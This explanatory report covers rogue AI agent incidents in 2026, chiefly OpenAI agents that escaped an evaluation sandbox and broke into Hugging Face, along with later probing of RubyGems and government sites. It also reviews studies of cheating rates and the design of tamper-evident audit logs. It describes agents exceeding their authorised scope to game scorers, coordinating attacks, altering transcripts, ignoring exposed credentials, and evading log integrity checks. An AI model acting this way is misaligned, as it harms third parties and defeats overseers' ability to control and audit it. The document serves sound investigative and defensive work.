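Hugging Face published its technical timeline on 27 July. Willison (2026) thought it detailed enough to serve as a crash course in modern security (*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents took 7,677 of those actions on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. On 9 July, they took 3,779 actions as they escaped and set up a base, two days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems.

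Most of this reconstruction was possible only because the attackers left logs on a code sandbox they had used. Hugging Face's first post called these the full log of the attacker's actions. The July summary refers only to the actions the company could recover, so the true number of actions is probably higher.

The recovered actions also didn't include the reasoning behind them. Hugging Face correctly identified the test and inferred that "the agent", in the singular, had been trying to steal its solutions. But Hugging Face couldn't see the message board inside OpenAI where some 700 agents had been discussing what they were looking for.

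### The outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents might have done something worse. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators write that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

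The investigators' material came in two parts. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and estimated that they had missed a few thousand more. The total of more than 70,000 therefore includes files as well as messages.

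The other part was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. The agents wrote this text before they acted, so it is better evidence of motive than the apologies Crane and Lemkin received.

OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts that contained signs of the intrusion. To check whether the set was complete, the investigators picked random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. When OpenAI repeated the test, it estimated that the set contained about 30% of the attack-related activity. On the investigators' third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the main board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact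 action that produced them, and another six to a likely author. The figure of about 1,200 participating agents is therefore well supported.

The count of about 700 attackers is less certain because it relies on a model's reading of the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them in twelve sweeps, each looking for one kind of behaviour. For every stretch of text, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then studied the top-rated examples and a random sample, and wrote up the results for the investigators to spot-check. The 700 figure came from a sweep for agents that attacked Hugging Face or did work that clearly served the attack, such as searching for the company's credentials.

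GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. The investigators did not see it lie in its analysis, but they think they might have missed a lie. They did find it too sympathetic. In one transcript, an agent with stolen credentials submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the behaviour was less worrying because other agents on the board had approved it.

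The investigators also could not run experiments on the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. But the main findings rest on more than the classifier. The message board is direct evidence that the agents organised the attack together, and the investigators read many of the messages themselves.

### What the agents wrote

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classed understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and interest in solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not check the labels closely, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to separate.

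This partly corrects Hugging Face's account and OpenAI's technical report, which describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Many agents already had a way to get their answer but lacked, or thought they lacked, a way to make it look honestly earned. To Hugging Face, an agent downloading private test data would have looked much the same whether it wanted to find an answer or to make one look legitimate.

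Agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what an agent did.

One agent, however, judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another had found working email credentials on the hijacked machine and considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for permission, but agent 38148C vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. That agent was apparently the same one that had posted the stolen credentials and built the malicious dataset, so it evidently objected to deceiving a researcher by email even though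 it was willing to help break into a company.

Hardly any agents considered telling a person. A model searched all the transcripts and found ten possible cases, and the investigators consider three to six of them genuine. None of those agents told anyone. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another noted that there was no user to notify, and did not look for another way to report the problem. The model may have missed some cases, but an actual attempt to alert someone would have been hard to overlook, and OpenAI's account of how it learned of the attack doesn't mention one.

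Some agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one action when they had carried out another. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Every instance they found was a small and obvious test, though they could not rule out subtler ones. Agents also tried to remove earlier transcript entries, apparently without success. The agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the automated scorer and only rarely about hiding from people.

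OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. They could both be right if OpenAI's monitors read a different record, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy.

### Why it happened

OpenAI first said that the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and without malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, took a similar view. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious while mapping out what it could do. The transcripts support this view on the agents' purpose, since nearly everything they did began as an attempt to pass a test. But the transcripts that became public a month later contradict Fortune's further claim that the AI did not know it was hacking.

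In August OpenAI expanded the explanation, calling the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and the influence of other agents' messages, all with the normal safeguards off. Some evidence supports this. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A separate model that reviews risky tool calls in OpenAI's coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

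Those results are preliminary and come from OpenAI. They are somewhat reassuring for its customers, but less so for anyone in Hugging Face's position. Developers will keep testing dangerous abilities with safeguards off to learn what a model can do, and during those tests outsiders depend on the sandbox to protect them.

The Decoder and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, both describe the incident as a loss of control by OpenAI. OpenAI's chronology is the strongest evidence for this reading. Its staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May, connected an alert to ExploitGym in June, discovered the takeover of Artifactory in July, and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI concedes some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. It also says the monitoring it has since introduced, in which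 a model reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

A better sandbox would probably have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what the agents were willing to do once they found a way out. For that reason, others regard the incident chiefly as evidence of misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Cotra calls it "a major warning shot" and says it may be the last. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", and lists four patterns of misalignment behind the attack: cheating for reward, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents.

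OpenAI traced some of these patterns to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This trend and the agents' own statements that the attack was out of bounds are strong evidence that the model had learned to put passing a test above the limits it was given.

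The transcripts contain much less evidence of anything more sinister. The investigators found little reasoning about evading people and no aim that went far beyond the test and helping other agents with theirs. It is harder to judge how specific the behaviour was to this model, because OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from the investigators' report.

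## How often do AI agents cause this kind of harm?

Nobody knows how often AI agents wipe databases or break into other people's systems. AI companies do not publish the total number of agent runs, which is needed to calculate a rate. The count of harmful runs is also incomplete, because most incidents become public only when a victim posts about them or a company discloses them. Crane wrote about the PocketOS deletion while the data was still missing, but a firm that restores its data from a backup the same day has little reason to report the loss.

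### Tallies of reported incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory that collects users' reports of AI misbehaviour from the social network X. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds the observatory. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the study behind the project, argues that laboratory tests can bring out behaviour that may never occur in ordinary use, so researchers also need evidence from outside the laboratory.

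The study found nearly 700 cases. Only some resemble the wipes Wizard Watcher cited, because they include chatbots ignoring instructions or deceiving their users as well as agents deleting emails and files without permission. The observatory later logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives the exact numbers as 306 for July and 158 for June, with 1,664 for the year so far. If that total runs from January to July, the other five months averaged 240 cases each, which would make June unusually quiet and July only about a quarter above the January-to-May average.

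Even that rise is hard to interpret. More people may have been using agents in July, and the mid-month news about Hugging Face may have prompted more of them to post about their own bad experiences.

Public incident databases are a worse guide to numbers, because one entry can cover a single incident or hundreds. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents in the news. A single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026), covers all of the nearly 700 cases in the British study. Counting entries would give these cases together the same weight as one deleted database that made the news.

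The largest collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has 3,607 published reports. Its makers gathered complaints from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, and used a language model to sort them by type and severity. They describe the results as "reports, not verified events". The model labeled 622 reports, or 17.2%, as destructive actions, and 49 as misuse of credentials. It rated 121, or 3.4%, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Almost four in five reports involved no real damage or a recoverable loss. The published totals give type and severity separately, so they do not show how many of the destructive actions were severe. An accompanying essay with the same title puts the worst losses at thousands of dollars.

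Such a collection can overstate or understate the share of severe incidents. People are more likely to write about a disaster than a nuisance, which would overstate it. But programmers use GitHub to report small faults, and a company that has lost its customers' data may write nothing on its lawyers' advice, which would both understate it. Cyera's collection has a similar weakness.

METR keeps a smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. A developer that publishes more detail will have more incidents in the catalogue, so these counts don't show whether Anthropic's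 agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

### Attacks that surfaced months later

Several discoveries in September 2026 showed how incomplete the public record had been. Early that month, Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. They used the wiki from late May to late June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and did little harm beyond taking over pages on someone else's site. But Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used in this way.

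One of those sites was RubyGems, a public library of code packages for the programming language Ruby. On 11 and 12 May, someone uploaded more than 2,000 packages to it. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed over 500 malicious packages. Security companies could not tell what the attacker wanted, because the packages were collecting public information from UK local government websites.

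Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) gave the likely answer in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They attributed the packages to agents working on web research tasks. RubyDoc.info, a separate site, automatically builds documentation for new packages, and the agents had used this process to run their own code on its machines. The agents had also tried to steal RubyGems users' keys through a flaw that nobody had yet reported. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the agents succeeded.

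The evidence for OpenAI's involvement is circumstantial but fairly strong. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, although an impostor could have added that. The software developer Simon Willison was more convinced by the overlap with the wiki, where agents had sought similar information with similar tricks. Willison (2026) was troubled that OpenAI had apparently never told RubyGems, which would mean the company either could not find the attack in its own logs or knew and kept quiet.

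Later in September, the research lab Transluce traced agents through another service, urlquery.net, a security tool that opens a web address for a user and reports what it finds. An agent with restricted internet access can use it to fetch pages it cannot reach directly. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) collected about 30,000 scans that agents may have requested between November 2025 and September 2026.

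Cable and colleagues inferred from how the requests developed that agents were responsible. On 6 March 2026, for example, someone tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The requests first went directly to the data, then through a service that turns web pages into plain text. When both approaches failed, the next request contained a custom program in the web address. From mid-April, thousands of requests used the same technique. They went to many of the data sources that the agents on the German wiki had sought, and they collapsed on the same day as the activity there.

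Cable and colleagues are fairly confident about the activity from 6 March onwards. They are less sure about bursts of requests in November 2025 for theme park statistics and Thai government data, because those requests were simpler and could have come from different agents. The latest similar activity they found was on 16 September, a week before they published.

Agents tried to hack three websites after failing to get data from them by ordinary means. On 25 and 26 May they targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library. Their methods included SQL injection, which hides database commands in a request to a website, and path traversal, which requests files outside the site's public folder. On 28 May they tried Data USA, a provider of public statistics, and on 20 and 21 June the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on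 Data USA and the Australian institute to the agents from the wiki because the targets, tactics and timing match, but they do not directly link the New Mexico attempt to those agents.

Each attempt involved only a few probes, and Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any had worked, but they could not examine the private scans that urlquery.net also allows. On the day the study came out, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that Australia said an agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information. The security firm Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours reviewing public data. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rogue Agents Investigation*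 that agents had got into staging environments, and could not rule out access to sensitive data because some records were erased or inaccessible.

*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published a week after the first study, reported two more failed attempts. In one of them, on 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, one of which carried a simple SQL injection. The agents were apparently trying to answer a single question from a public benchmark, about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states. That is one hacking attempt in more than 200,000 requests, but also one in a single question, so the rate depends heavily on which unit is counted.

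In the other case, 13 of 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada contained an attack. The agents seemed to be looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute those requests to OpenAI.

### Tests with a known number of runs

Researchers who run their own tests at least know how many attempts the agents made. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI measured agents' hacking ability with the models' safety filters off. Across 122 attempts at two challenges, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the report quoted in Willison (2026), *Incident Report*. The agents targeted real people and organisations, but AISI knows of no resulting harm. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the agents ran on models from both companies.

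That rate is high, but the agents had hacking tasks and no filters, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent fixing a login page would cause this kind of harm.

Days earlier, AISI had published a study of cheating in its hacking tests. It counted as cheating any action that went outside a task's scope or broke an explicit rule, and it did not prompt the models to cheat. *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, the highest share among the five models tested. The lowest was 7.8%, for Claude Mythos Preview. The attempts ranged from searching the web for a published solution to attacking systems outside the task. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the language model it used to find cheating may have missed some.

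Measured rates vary widely with the method. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the basic instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. Two earlier audits had found 0.3% and 3.4%, but part of the gap arises because the 0.3% is a share of all logs, while the other two figures are shares of successes. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, the strictest warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs, though some models cheated more after a warning. This fits what happened at PocketOS and Replit, where written rules did not stop the agents.

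The most recent comparison is a test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat to complete everyday tasks, running 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeating each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, but the margins of error are wide, with a plausible range for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

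An agent can cheat without destroying anything anyone needs, for example by tampering with a scoring program, but cheating can also destroy data. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. If that had been a company's only copy, the result would have looked much like the wipes in Wizard Watcher's release.

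All these tests were of single agents, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face encouraged one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied that effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to see. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A rate measured on single agents could therefore be far too low for a large group that shares messages.

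### Why a low rate can still matter

None of these tests measures how often an agent destroys a production database. The true rate could be very low and still produce a steady supply of victims. Suppose that one run in 100,000 ends in a destructive error. That figure is invented for illustration. A million runs would then produce

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 destructive errors on average.

Suppose 1,000 companies share those million runs equally. Each has about a 1% chance of an accident, so about 990 would have no accidents and about ten would have one like Crane's. Companies could therefore give very different accounts of how safe their agents are, all accurate to their own experience.

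A test of ordinary size could not detect such a rate. If a model completed 475 runs without destroying anything, as many runs as AISI gave GPT-5.4, its true rate of destructive errors could still be as high as one in 160 runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without an error.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If agents copy one another, as in Vaid's experiments, the average can stay at ten while the errors cluster, with long periods without errors and then one large incident.

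### Is there a general pattern?

Wizard Watcher's release implies that the wipes and the Hugging Face attack are part of a wider problem. There is good evidence for one part of this claim, that agents sometimes exceed their limits when they cannot finish a task within them. This has happened in tests and in ordinary use, with models from several developers. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes three incidents in which OpenAI or Anthropic models took unauthorised action against real systems. In October, volunteers working with Transluce found models from MiniMax, xAI and the GLM family trying to get around registration and bot checks on a US government website, according to Transluce's *Incident Investigations*. The volunteers did not establish that any attempt had worked.

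The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations, reached a similar view in September. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said the Hugging Face attack was "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals". The panel also blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity.

The evidence on serious attacks against outsiders is narrower than the number of incidents suggests. The wiki, RubyGems, Australian and Hugging Face cases all happened within about two months of one another and involved agents that OpenAI was running, or probably was. Cable and colleagues think agents may have learned to get around access limits during one or more training runs, though they have not proved it. If so, the four cases are better treated as one problem at OpenAI than as independent evidence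 of an industry-wide problem.

Destructive mistakes are more widespread, since hundreds of separate users have reported them, but most reported misbehaviour did little lasting damage. The release's examples are therefore extreme cases of a common problem, and a prospective customer cannot use them to estimate the chance of a wipe in its own systems. A company that recorded its agents' runs could at least work out what share of those runs involved an accident or near miss.

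## How does an audit trail record an agent's actions, and can it be altered?

To count its agents' near misses or explain a bad deletion, a company needs to know which commands the agents ran, which database each command reached, and what people thought they were approving.

### What an entry contains

This invented entry continues the earlier example, in which a developer asked an agent to find out why customers could not log in:

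```
Time         12 November 2026, 14:07:31 UTC
Agent        login-helper 2.3, running on model M-5
Acting for   D. Reyes, developer
Task         Find out why customers cannot log in and fix the problem
Step         Tool call 11 of run 8841
Credential   Database administrator key no. 52
Tool         Run a command on the production database
Arguments    DROP TABLE accounts
Approval     D. Reyes, 14:06:40. Text shown: "Repair accounts table"
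Result       Success. Table deleted
```

Reyes approved a repair, but the command deleted the accounts table. If the log contained only "approved: yes", it would look as if Reyes had chosen the deletion. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore includes the approver's identity, the time and the text the approver saw in the record of each approval.

Many systems record much less. A draft submitted to the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet) assessed whether approval records in five systems identify a person or a named role. Four did not, and the fifth was unclear. In a system that doesn't identify the approver, the record would be the same whether an engineer read the arguments before approving or a script approved everything.

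The credential field records the key's number instead of the key itself, so that people who can read the log can't use it to get the key. The log also records the versions of the agent and its model, which helps investigators check whether a run of bad deletions began with an update.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also record which safety rules the system checked, what the agent had read beforehand, and whether another agent had given it the task. What an agent read can matter as much as the command it ran. At DataTalks.Club, `terraform destroy` was dangerous because Terraform had loaded the old state file.

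Another IETF draft, on agent identity, sets a shorter minimum that includes the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision to allow it and the time. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that this minimum leaves out the arguments that determine an action's effect. An entry could meet the minimum by recording that an agent asked to delete a table, without recording which table.

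Microsoft Azure's system writes one entry when a tool call starts and another when it ends, with a shared identifier to pair them. If the call crashes the machine, the opening entry may survive. *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026) also requires an entry for every tool call that a rule blocks. These entries are especially useful for counting near misses, since a blocked deletion leaves no damage to notice.

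### Where the recording happens

The harness is the easiest place to record from, since the instruction, the model's text, the tool calls and the approvals pass through it. But it may miss what happens inside a tool call. If an agent writes a script that sends a hundred deletion requests, the harness may log only that the agent ran a script. *Soei* (2026) reports that the logs coding tools keep are also incomplete, differ between vendors and change format without notice.

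An agent with broad access to its own machine may also be able to alter the harness's log. During the ExploitGym runs, some of OpenAI's agents found a way to make a transcript show an action other than the one they had taken.

A gateway is a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools and records each request before passing it on. The company can keep the gateway's log on a machine the agent cannot reach. But the gateway misses any request that takes another route. For example, an agent with a command line might find a token in a file and use it to contact a web service directly. Some gateways sit between the agent and its model instead. Halo-record's developer, brian_kuan, explains in *Show HN* that such a gateway cannot detect the agent's own code reading a database, writing a file or sending an email.

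Software on the device can record which programs start, which files they open and which connections they make, so it could detect the requests the script sends. *AgentSight* (2025) does this with eBPF, which observes programs from inside the operating system, and tries to match the activity to the agent's intent. *AgentTrace* (2026) argues that device-level methods generally reveal little about what an agent intended or inferred. These methods also cover only the device, so they may record a request to a hosting company but not what the company's systems did with it.

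The receiving system, such as the database or hosting service, has the best evidence of what took effect. Its records show the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026). But these records usually don't include the agent's task or the approval, and the agent's owner may have to ask another company for them. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's paper, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, proposes that the user's software, the agent and the receiving service each keep records with shared identifiers, so that an auditor can join them.

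Comparing logs can also expose omissions. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, an agent's log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The company could have avoided that ambiguity by giving the agent its own account.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

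An ordinary log is a file or a database table, and someone with permission to write to it can often change an old line without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0, which is often a string of zeros.

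Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy hash function. A number stands for the text of each entry. The function adds the previous entry's hash to that number, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits as the new entry's hash. For the first entry, the previous hash is set to 0.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the error log | 214 | (0 + 214) × 37 = 7,918 | 918 |
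| 2. Delete the accounts table | 530 | (918 + 530) × 37 = 53,576 | 576 |
| 3. Report the task complete | 305 | (576 + 305) × 37 = 32,597 | 597 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "List the accounts table", which has the number 112. Its hash should now be (918 + 112) × 37 = 38,110, shortened to 110, but the log still has 576. If the editor replaces 576 with 110, the hash of entry 3 should then be (110 + 305) × 37 = 15,355, shortened to 355, but the log has 597. In a longer log, every later hash would be wrong too.

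The toy function is easy to cheat because an entry numbered 1,530 would also give entry 2 the hash 576, so someone could swap it in unnoticed. Real audit trails commonly use SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

### What a hash chain misses

Someone who controls the whole log can change both hashes, from 576 to 110 and from 597 to 355. The altered log then passes every check. Only someone who had already noted the original final hash, 597, could detect the change.

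A hash chain therefore protects a customer against the company that keeps the log only if someone outside the company holds a recent hash. The outsider doesn't need the log, since one hash covers every entry before it. The company can still rewrite any entries added after that hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a log of 10,000 entries by tampering with it at ten positions. The hash chain exposed nine of the ten edits but missed the change to the last entry, because no later hash covered it. Detecting the other nine depended on the editor leaving the later hashes unchanged. The chain exposed none of the forks, in which someone makes two versions of a log with the same beginning and shows them to different people. Each version was internally consistent, so the researchers could detect the forks only by comparing the versions with hashes published elsewhere.

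No chain can reveal an action that nobody recorded. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent takes two permitted actions and logs both. In the other, it also takes a forbidden action and does not log it. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who has only the log cannot tell which history happened. Giving an outsider the latest hash does not help, because the hash covers only what is in the log.

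Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. A company that wants to improve an ordinary log may therefore benefit more from adding a separate record of the same actions than from adding a hash chain.

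### Signatures, timestamps and Merkle trees

The recorder digitally signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that secret key. An intruder who can edit the log but lacks the secret key cannot produce valid signatures for the altered entries. But the company that runs the recorder has the key, so it could rewrite the log and sign it again.

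An outside timestamp makes it harder to alter the log undetected. The company sends a hash of the log to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs the two together without seeing the log itself. If the company later rewrites the log, the new hash will not match the stamped one, and an honest authority will not backdate a new stamp. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the related point that outsiders must still trust the operator if the operator controls the append-only log.

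A timestamp does not rule out a fork, because a company could have both versions of the trail stamped and choose between them later. A public list of hashes helps if everyone sees the same list. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for website security certificates, works on this principle, but a dishonest log operator could still show different lists to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts a remedy in which several independent witnesses sign each new hash before anyone accepts it.

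Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain instead. They estimate that publishing one hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They consider this worthwhile mainly when two organisations are in dispute and have not agreed in advance on an outsider to trust. For a company's internal audits, they recommend a hash chain on storage that does not allow overwriting.

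A hash chain is also awkward when someone needs to check only one entry. To connect an early entry to the latest hash, the checker needs the data behind every later link, which may concern other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. The recorder hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, is left. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of four entries, the root is

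H(H(a || b) || H(c || d)).

To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, its owner supplies only that entry, the hash d and the combined hash H(a || b), so the other three entries stay private. The checker calculates c from the entry, combines c with d, combines H(a || b) with that result, and compares the final hash with a root held outside the company.

A log of four entries requires two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 17,600 entries, about as many as the actions Hugging Face recovered, needs 15, because 17,600 falls between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768). At 32 bytes each, they total 480 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier demonstration by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof.

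### Halo-record

Halo-record is a package that a developer adds to an agent with one line of code. It then writes a record to a file for every tool call, model call, data access and approval. It can also import records from gateways and other monitoring tools, and it labels each record with its source.

According to its documentation, the halo-record package puts each record into a standard format, because even an extra space would change the hash, and then calculates the record's SHA-256 hash. To form a chain, each record includes the previous record's hash, or 64 zeros if it is the first.

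A witness outside the company periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. It does not receive the records themselves. If the company later deletes a day's records and recalculates the chain, the new version will not match what the witness stored.

According to the documentation, a chain held only by its operator proves that nobody edited or reordered the records, but not that the records are complete. The operator could delete the records of a bad day and "re-seal the chain". In the launch thread, a reader called derdi asked why the operator could not also edit a record and re-seal the chain. The objection is correct, because without a witness the chain reveals tampering only by people who cannot, or do not bother to, recalculate the later hashes.

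brian_kuan replied that the protection comes from publishing hashes on a schedule, and that a customer would notice a missed one. This depends on customers demanding the schedule and checking it. Another reader pointed out that no well-known organisation was hosting a witness. Kuan plans to fund the project by offering a hosted one, and told Zorz in August that the early users were mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

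### The SCITT draft

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is a general design for making signed statements that others can check later. The IETF published it in June 2026 as *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). Two months earlier, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) had proposed a way to apply it to agents.

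In Emirdag's design, the company running the agent signs a record of each important action and sends it to an independent custodian. The custodian checks the record, adds it to a log that allows no deletions and returns a signed receipt. An auditor, regulator or insurer can later verify the record without the company's cooperation.

The draft requires a record of every "material action". This covers actions that transfer money, change a contract, access regulated data, significantly affect a person, or change an outside system in a way that is hard to undo. Deleting a production database would qualify, but reading a token from a local file might not. An investigator could then have a well-protected record of the deletion but not of where the agent found the token.

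Each record identifies the company, the agent and its model version, and gives the time and the outcome. The permissions the agent held and the person it acted for are optional. Tool calls appear with hashes of their inputs and outputs, so an investigator would need another source to read the actual command. The formula for the chain adds two items to the usual ones:

chain hash = SHA-256(content hash || previous chain hash || time || agent identifier)

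Anyone can check when an action took place, and which agent the company named, without opening the record. For a full check, the checker recalculates the content hash and then the chain hash, verifies the company's signature, and confirms that the record's number is one higher than the previous record's.

Emirdag writes that a gap in the numbering would be evidence of suppression even if an attacker controlled the recording software. Removing a record that already has a number leaves a gap, but the software could also drop an action before numbering it, which leaves none. Emirdag acknowledges that the company and the custodian could forge or suppress records together.

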